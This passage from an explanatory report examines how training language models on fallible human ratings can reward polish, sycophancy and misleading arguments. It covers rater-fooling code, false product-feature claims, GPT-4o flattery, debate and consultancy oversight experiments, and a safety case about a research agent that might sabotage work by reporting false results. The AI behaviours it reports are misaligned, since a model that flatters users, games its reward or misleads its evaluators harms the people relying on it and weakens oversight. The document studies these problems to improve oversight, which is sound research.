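Here p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) is the new model's probability, and both averages are over the new model's answers. The number β sets how much a departure costs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

At the best p, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so r(y) − β ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula. If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^(1/β).

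Suppose a rater can't tell right answers from wrong ones and rewards only polish, giving 1 to a polished answer and 0 to a plain one. Half of the starting model's answers are polished, half are right, and polish is unrelated to correctness. With β = 0.5, each polished answer gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and each plain one a weight of 1, so the polished share rises from 50% to 7.4 / 8.4 = 88%.

| | Before training | After training |
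|---|---|---|
| Polished and right | 25% | 44% |
| Polished and wrong | 25% | 44% |
| Plain and right | 25% | 6% |
| Plain and wrong | 25% | 6% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 88% |
| Correct answers | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 88% |

A developer who looks only at approval sees a gain of 38 percentage points, but the model is right exactly as often as before. The false positive rate has also risen by 38 points, even though the rater judges in the same way, because nearly all the wrong answers now have the feature that the rater approves of.

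Correctness falls if polished answers are wrong more often than plain ones. This could happen if a model writes smoothly when it invents a source and awkwardly when it admits that it couldn't find one. If 60% of polished answers and 40% of plain ones are wrong, the same training lowers correctness from 50% to 42%. If those error rates are swapped, correctness rises to 58%, and the rater has helped without knowing anything about the subject.

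Most raters can spot some errors. If correctness and polish are again unrelated, but raters score a right answer half a point higher than an equally polished wrong one, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 73%. If raters can barely tell right from wrong, and score right answers only 0.05 higher on average, the share rises to 52%. RLHF can therefore make a model more accurate on questions its raters understand but only more polished on questions they don't.

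Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated, among the starting model's answers, with exp(r/β). For a trait that each answer either has or lacks, the change in its share is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's starting share, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it, and Z is the average weight of all answers. In the polish example, this is 0.25 × 6.4 / 4.2, or 38 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) means that training has little to work on when a trait is very rare or almost universal. If only 1% of the starting model's answers had been polished, the share would have risen to just 7%.

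### Agreeing with the user

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia and say they think it is Sydney. Raters then compare answers that accept this belief with answers that correct it.

Whether the reward model learns to favour agreement depends on how often and how strongly raters prefer agreeing answers. For each pair of answers in which only one agrees with the user, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose that answer, and average these over all the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, a positive average means that agreeing answers get higher rewards on average, and light training on those rewards will make the model more sycophantic.

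When raters firmly reject the falsehoods they recognise, those few rejections can outweigh a mild preference for agreeing answers elsewhere. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model will slightly favour correction. The guarantee applies only to light training, because under stronger training a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the effect.

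Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the user's false belief. The second reason makes sycophancy partly a problem of expertise, since a rater who shares the belief will think the correction is wrong. They conjecture that the problem is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, but they haven't tested this.

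One study tested whether existing reward models favour agreement. A model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of factual questions that included a user's wrong suggestion. Public reward models then scored the answers, and no people judged them. The reward models favoured correction on most questions, but agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40%. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions as the number of answers grew, and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

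*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in five reward models. The study used only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred that answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

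Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway. The users who had given thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were judging answers in their own conversations, which is the situation Shapira and colleagues worry about. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

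### Training against hurried raters

None of this shows whether a trained model's wrong answers convince people or only score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with two seven-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by today's standards.

They distinguish three rewards. The first is true correctness, which is what the developer wants. The second is the verdict of a human evaluator, who may be hurried or mistaken. The third is the automatic score used in training, which only approximates such verdicts. A model that learns to exploit the automatic score may or may not also fool the evaluator. For example, people will notice if it produces gibberish that scores well.

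One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. A version of Llama 2 had to choose an option and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained the model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such questions and one that had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena.

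The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues based the reward on how they saw people check programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators and higher than the 0.49 between evaluators' verdicts and true correctness.

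For the final judgments, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators saw answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. Each task had 250 questions.

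| | Passages, reward from judgments of arguments | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

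The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so any change in the rates isn't due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

One can also work out how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers and how many to right ones. Each newly approved answer adds an approval. It also adds an error if the answer is wrong, or removes one if it is right. So if correctness didn't change, approvals of wrong answers rose by half the sum of the changes in approval and error, and approvals of right answers rose by half the difference.

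In programming, the changes were 14.3 and 14.4 points, so essentially all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 8.4 percentage points as a share of all answers, and approved right answers rose by about 1 point. With the reward from judgments of arguments, approved wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by about 4.8. These results are worse than the polish example, where approvals of right and wrong answers rose equally.

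An error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice is worse than guessing, and reversing every verdict would have lowered it to 41.5%. The scoring may explain part of this. Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as disagreeing with the model, so an evaluator who was unsure about a right answer was marked wrong. But this rule can't explain the rise in false positives, because being unsure about a wrong answer counted as catching it.

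These evaluators lacked time more than expertise. A typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and they had only three minutes, all of which they used. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who answered the same questions without a time limit and needed no special knowledge to do so. So the experiment doesn't measure what happens when raters have plenty of time but don't understand the subject. Such raters might be even easier to mislead.

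Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. A few gullible people don't account for the rise in errors either, since the error rate rose for nine of the ten programmers, and for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two experiments with passages. Wen and colleagues had already dismissed applicants who blindly agreed with the model during practice.

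### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, the model often defended a wrong option badly. It might start by arguing for A and end by arguing for B, or invent a quotation unrelated to the question. After training, it argued for one option throughout, and the evidence it invented was more relevant. In an answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

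Training changed the programs in ways that made errors harder for evaluators to catch. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found the code harder to follow and relied on running tests. These programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to spot.

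"Mislead" here refers to the effect on evaluators and doesn't imply an intention to deceive. A program that works for small numbers but fails for large ones passes simple tests, so rewarding models for passing simple tests makes such programs more common. Wen and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour in their own model with a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of it. The method did little better than guessing, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

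In a control experiment, the reward was true correctness, which for programming meant passing every test in APPS. On a random subset of 160 questions per task, the models became more accurate, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imitation rewards. Evaluators of the programs also became better calibrated. On the passage questions, the model was not rewarded for better explanations, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "not sure". This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

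### Objections to the experiment

The most serious objection is that the question-answering model may not have had access to the passage. Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data lists the question and the two options as the model's inputs, but not the passage. The passage is also missing from the inputs listed for the reward model trained on judgments of arguments. If these lists are complete, the question-answering model had to argue about a story it couldn't read, and the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded, which would make it very close to the imaginary rater who sees only polish.

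Users who ask a product about a document usually supply it. A model that can read the document can earn approval more easily, by finding the right answer. The passage experiments may therefore greatly overstate how much RLHF misleads people when the model has the evidence. The description isn't entirely clear about whether the model lacked the passage, because Wen and colleagues also report arguments that quoted real fragments of it. The model may have had some access to the text or remembered it from its original training.

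The control partly addresses this objection. Rewarding true correctness raised accuracy on the passages, so the model could improve at the task to some degree. But the control doesn't show how large the misleading effect would have been if the model and the reward model had both had access to the passage. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the training with the passage included.

The programming experiment avoids this weakness because the model received the full problem, but no human ratings went into its training reward. Wen and colleagues designed the reward to resemble hurried evaluators' checks. A reward model trained on thousands of real verdicts might have picked up more than the two easy tests could show. With only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rate was also barely significant (p = 0.049).

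So neither task is a clean test of ordinary RLHF, though they have different weaknesses and their results point in the same direction. Wen and colleagues note that they tested only two kinds of task, asked evaluators only whether answers were right or wrong, and didn't vary the evaluators' ability. Giving some evaluators three minutes and others an hour would show how much of the effect disappears when evaluators have more time.

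### Rating advice before and after the outcome

A rater can also lack information that thinking harder wouldn't provide. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot which television has 8K resolution may have no way to check the reply before buying. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address this in *RLHS* by asking for the rating later, once the customer has learned whether the purchase met their needs.

The researchers trained one version of a shopping assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the outcome. A larger language model played the customer and gave all the training ratings. For the final test, 200 people recruited through Prolific chose between products using one assistant or the other. Utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. It was at most 1 for buying a suitable product, and lower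 if a cheaper product was also suitable.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, even though one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. A developer comparing their immediate ratings would have seen no important difference. This is strong evidence about the ratings, which came from real people, but weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because that feedback came from a simulated customer that may have been easier to please than a person.

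*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, used models from the earlier project to examine what the assistants had learned to say. When the assistant had information that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed in 11.8% of cases that the product had the feature before training on immediate ratings, and in 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% of cases.

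The training doesn't seem to have removed the model's knowledge of the facts. The researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave to each answer as its belief. After training, its statements to customers depended much less on these beliefs. Giving the model better information may therefore not fix the problem, since it made false claims even when it had the correct information.

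Another language model classified these statements. In two studies, with 1,200 and 300 human participants, its classifications for the broader categories of misleading language matched the majority's 70–90% of the time. But the participants agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, so what counted as "misleading" depended partly on who was judging. The false claims about features are easier to verify. The effect was much smaller outside the shop. Across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, each of four types of misleading language rose by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points.

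Waiting for the outcome works well for televisions because the buyer soon finds out what the television can do. But a patient who recovers may never learn that the chatbot's advice was wrong, and the consequences of bad structural engineering can take decades to appear. *RLHS* avoided the wait by having a language model simulate the outcomes during training. This is easy for a shop with a complete table of product features, but for a question that the best specialists can't answer, the simulation would need the knowledge that the rater lacks.

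### Removing one bias at a time

Developers try to correct reward models for many of these biases, but Fein and colleagues found that the corrections can go too far. They tested how often reward models preferred right answers to wrong ones in school mathematics, first with concise right answers and then with wordy ones. An older reward model favoured wordiness, but several newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, penalised it and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

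Reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without such a phrase than with it. Training on these scores would make a model more likely to sound sure, whether or not it was right.

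Some of these biases can be reduced with little effort. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which they differed, and removed it. This method reduced both the penalty for hedging and length bias without much loss of overall accuracy. It didn't work for sycophancy, because removing the direction for agreement with the user also made the reward model less likely to favor agreement when the user was right. Fein and colleagues didn't trace any of these biases to particular raters, and some could have come from the underlying language models or from other training data.

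Removing one bias may also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a modern reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the confidence expressed in the answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

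The proposed explanation for the decline is that caveats take up words, so a model that has to be brief drops them, and reward models score the resulting confident answers higher. This is plausible, but the shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts. The experiment used answer keys instead of human judges to score the answers, so it can't show whether people would have noticed the decline.

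In the runs without a length penalty, training on the reward model didn't change accuracy or expressed confidence. RLHF therefore doesn't always make a model more misleading, even with an imperfect reward model. The effect also depends on the strength of the training and the traits of the starting model, as the formula for p(1 − p) suggests.

A developer could easily miss such a side effect by testing the corrected reward model only on a fixed collection of answers. The length bias would appear to be gone, but the developer might not see what a newly trained model would do instead. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend training a model on the corrected reward and measuring at least the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of its answers.

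### Answers that a program can check

Developers can avoid most of these problems when a program can check whether answers are right. If the reward in the polish example were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same training would raise correctness from 50% to 88% and leave polish at 50%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias in this kind of reward is a fault in the check, while a learned reward may be biased because it accurately reflects what raters prefer.

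The automatic check has to be thorough, though. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment used automatic tests as the reward. The model learned to write programs that fooled evaluators when it was rewarded for passing only the two simplest tests, but it got better at programming when it was rewarded for passing all of them. A developer with poor tests can therefore get the same misleading programs without using human raters.

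Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical analysis of how rewards determine a model's behaviour, describes models that find an answer by a shortcut and then make up a justification for it. If only the answer counts, the model gets the same reward whether its derivation is valid or invented. The difference matters little to someone who just needs a number, but an invented derivation could badly mislead a student or an engineer who relies on it.

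Ratings can then determine which answer a model gives when the check treats several as equal. Suppose two programs pass all the tests, and a developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for the one human raters would prefer. With β = 0.5, the bonus multiplies the preferred program's odds against the other by only about 1.2, but with β = 0.02, it multiplies them by about 148. Xu shows more generally that when several answers are tied for best, a tiny change in reward can completely change which one is best, and that rewarding some randomness in the model's choices makes the change more gradual. The bonus is harmless if both programs work, but if one has a bug that the tests miss, raters' taste may determine which program users get.

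When no automatic check exists, as with a legal memo or research report, developers may write rubrics or have another model grade the answers. Somebody still has to judge whether the rubric and the grader are good.

Ratings also affect models never trained on them, because developers use ratings to choose between answers and between versions of a model. If the rater who notices only polish picks the best of four answers, and half of all answers are polished, the chosen answer will be polished 94% of the time. The same happens when a company tests several versions of a model on users and releases the favourite, even if an automatic check supplied every reward in training.

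## Whether assistance lets raters judge beyond their knowledge

Training on human ratings would do much less damage if raters could judge answers beyond their own knowledge. One idea is to have an AI help them, possibly the same one that wrote the answer. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Assistance should let raters catch more of the model's wrong answers. If the developer also wants raters to produce correct answers, raters with assistance have to be more accurate than someone who accepts whatever the model says. Assistance can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

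### Sandwiching

In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test such help. The model is sandwiched between non-experts, who know less about the task than it does, and experts, who are more reliable. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model by any technique that doesn't use what the experts have said or written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the technique and try again.

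*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses medical advice as an example. People with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book, and clinicians then check how well they did. The aim is to find a technique that works the first time, so that people can eventually use it on questions where no expert can check the result.

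Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model. That was easy to arrange in 2022, but specialists no longer outperform models on short science questions like GPQA's. Researchers now have to use harder tasks or artificially limit the model or the judge.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, in which people could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which covers many school, university and professional subjects. Another answered questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. All questions had four options. The results come from four people per task, who each answered 100 questions with the model and 100 without it.

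| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model clearly beat the model alone. Their scores also give a rough minimum for how often they were right when the model was wrong. On MMLU they scored 75.4%, 18.2 points above the model, so even if they accepted all its right answers, they must have correctly answered at least 43% of the questions it got wrong. The minimum for QuALITY is also 43%. Some of those correct answers may have come from the model itself, which did better when people made it reason step by step.

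The experiment was easier than real oversight in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one of the five original participants from each task for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). That makes sense in a study of non-experts, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help.

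### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these data in 2025, along with a replication by the same team. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One might expect the opposite if cross-examining the model made people accurate. The reanalysis suggests that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

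The message counts are weak evidence for this, because a hard question can cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. But by a rough calculation, the strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU. If people guess at random when they don't know, a score of 57.2% means they knew 43% of the answers. If they then took the model's answer to the other 57%, and the model was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 75.6%, close to their actual score of 75.4%.

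The close match is partly luck. Questions that people find hard are probably harder for the model too, which would lower the 75.6%. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points below the actual score, and the reanalysis found no link between accuracy and the number of messages. QuALITY participants could also check the model's claims, and some asked it for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

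This strategy works only while people know some answers that the model gets wrong. If the model is right about everything the rater knows, the two together will score exactly what the model scores alone. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment covered subjects that few participants knew, and people with a chatbot did slightly worse than the chatbot alone. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that when the AI was better than people at a task, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone.

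### How debate and consultancy work

In a debate, the rater hears an argument for each answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They argued that it would favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate on science-fiction stories from QuALITY. The judge, who hasn't read the story, sees a question with two possible answers and gives a probability for each. Two debaters who have the story each argue for one answer, writing their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge then comments and gives new probabilities, and the debaters reply in turn. Each turn can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software certifies as genuine. The judge decides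 when to end the debate.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who gives the right answer 80% after two extra rounds scores −0.42. One who gives it only 5% after two extra rounds scores about −4.4, so judges have a reason to report their doubt honestly.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge sees about as much text as in a debate. Michael and colleagues treat consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater hears only from a model that may be arguing for something false.

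Most of the participants were competitive debaters from New York University, and they took turns as debaters and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human experts in some sessions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues then used only language models as debaters. They hired 30 people to judge, kept the best 21 after a trial phase, and collected 953 test judgments on questions from the same collection. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

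| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |

The figures for human experts come from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the ten-point difference is only just significant (p = 0.04). Judges needed fewer rounds in debates, an average of 2.7 compared with 4 in consultancies. In Khan and colleagues' study, the advantage of debate was clearer, and judges' 88% accuracy with debate was close to the 89% people achieve when they can read the story. Letting the judge ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

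In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who had an incentive to hide it, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote that evidence.

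### More persuasive arguers

Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which couldn't see the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. When the judges were language models, their verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

A likely reason is that a story contains more good evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, so greater skill can help a debater more when arguing for the right answer. A consultant has no opponent, and the models Khan and colleagues used already argued well for true answers, so making them more persuasive mostly improved their arguments for false ones.

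The evidence for human judges is weaker. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were six points more accurate when people debated than when GPT-4 did, and six points less accurate when the consultant was a person rather than GPT-4. This fits the same pattern if people argued more persuasively than GPT-4. But neither difference is statistically significant, and GPT-4 also quoted much less of the story.

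### Lacking a text and lacking a training

These judges had not read the story but were able to understand it, so a single quoted sentence could be enough to settle a question. On average, human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story.

In the NMR example, the debater arguing for eight signals might quote a textbook's statement that symmetry makes some hydrogens equivalent. The other might reply with an equally genuine quotation stating that a certain kind of substituent removes the symmetry. To decide between them, the judge has to work out what the molecule looks like, and a judge who can't read a structural formula can't do that from quotations.

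Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts differed from the judges only in access to information, and that future models may also reason better than their judges. They add that without certified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. Kenton and colleagues later removed the hidden text but used language models as judges, and found that debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judges answer directly.

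### Debates about unfamiliar science

More recent studies have tested human judges without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 with the help of debate were right 70.1% of the time. Language models given personas with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Participants from Prolific chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

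People's accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), even though nobody had a hidden text to quote from. After a consultancy, it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

But 57.6% is not much above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way, so these judges may have done no better than guessing by the end. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance as well. Debate looks so good partly because its judges started below 50%.

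Accepting an AI's answer would almost certainly have worked better. Carro and colleagues also gave the statements to five commercial models that they considered weaker than the debaters. With no debate and no instructions to hold a particular belief, those models were right 85% to 93% of the time. Carro and colleagues don't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen the right statement by itself, but it is hard to believe the figure would have been below 57.6%.

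Combining several judges' answers helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues regrouped the answers and took a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confident verdicts were also more reliable. Across single judges and discussion groups combined, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

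The topics were unfamiliar, but at least some of the questions needed little training to answer. One asked about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, which a person could probably answer with a web search. A question like the NMR one would be a much harder test of debate, and none of these studies used one with human judges.

Much of the other recent work replaces the human judge with a weaker model. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. In one, debate made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flawed rewards less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison by Engels and colleagues across four games, in which debate was the most successful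 method for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised system. All the methods did worse as the supervised system got stronger.

### AI-written critiques

A critique is a simpler kind of help. An AI lists possible errors in the answer, and the rater decides whether the objections are sound. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticised their own output to help human evaluators.

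A good critique can help raters assess an answer they couldn't judge alone by giving them something specific to check. An objection such as "This answer ignores the symmetry of the product" shows them where to look, and they can check "the cited study had 40 patients, not 400" by opening the study. Raters still need enough knowledge to tell a sound objection from a mistaken one.

AI critics now find many errors by themselves. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Untrained raters also tend to miss omissions, so AI critics may not make up for that weakness.

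Litvak didn't count false alarms, which determine how much work is left for the rater. Suppose an AI report makes 100 claims, of which five are wrong. A critic that catches 71% of the errors and also flags 10% of the sound claims will flag about 13 claims, of which only three or four are wrong. The rater then has far fewer claims to check, but one who can't tell which flags are justified will either throw out nine or ten sound claims or start ignoring the critic.

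The AI conference AAAI tried out AI reviews for its 2026 meeting, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analysed 320 written comments from a survey about the trial. Some people who had received the reviews valued the technical mistakes that the AI had found and human reviewers had missed. Others complained that the AI had misread papers or made factual errors. These are opinions, so they don't show how often either happened.

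In the fact-checking audit from the section on experts, PhD students who read an AI agent's explanations did better than either they or the agent had done alone. But all of the improvement came from claims the agent got right, where the students' accuracy rose from 62% to 92%. On the 39 claims the agent got wrong, their accuracy fell from 59% to 49%. With the explanations, the students caught more errors in the reports but also adopted some of the agent's mistakes. These students were specialists who had already studied each claim.

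### Help compared with accepting the model's answer

Comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it would in practice. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. Outside such tests, models usually give the answer they rate as most likely, and on many questions they are right far more than half of the time. In open consultancy, the model picks its own side. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Carro and colleagues' study doesn't change this, because it used ordinary consultancy.

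A method can still be useful for oversight even when it is less accurate than simply accepting the model's answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge listens to a debate between its answer and the alternative. The table compares a judge as accurate as those in Michael and colleagues' human debates with one as accurate as Carro and colleagues' participants, assuming that each is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong.

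| | Judge with 84% accuracy | Judge with 57.6% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 84% | 58% |
| Right answers rejected | 16% | 42% |
| Approved answers that are right | 98% | 92% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 37% | 13% |

Both judges are less accurate than someone who accepts every answer, who would be right 90% of the time. But only about 2% of the answers the first judge approves are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers, and more than a third of the answers this judge rejects are wrong. A developer could send the rejected answers to a specialist. The second judge's verdicts barely change the odds that an answer is wrong, and sending this judge's rejections to a specialist would mean sending almost half of all the answers.

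The assumption that judges do equally well when the model is wrong is probably too generous. In these experiments, the researchers assigned the wrong answer, and the debater arguing for the right one usually had the means to defend it. When a model makes its own mistake, both debaters are copies of a model that got the question wrong. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Elasky and colleagues that debate without a hidden text helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model answers ten to the NMR question because it overlooked a symmetry, the copy arguing for eight may well overlook it too.

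## How much a human rating can support a safety case

A safety case can use the verdicts of fallible raters if somebody knows how often they are wrong and in which direction. In the simplest example, the medical chatbot from the first section, doctors grade the answers and the developer reports how many they called dangerous. People also judge whether a model's harmful advice would work, how large a risk is, and whether the argument as a whole is sound.

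### What safety cases ask of people

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through a form of debate. One copy breaks its answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a judge's verdict determines their rewards. The developer then has to show that

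- training has taught the agent to play this game about as well as it can be played;
- an agent that plays it well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases;
- that share stays small while the company uses the agent;
- so few errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

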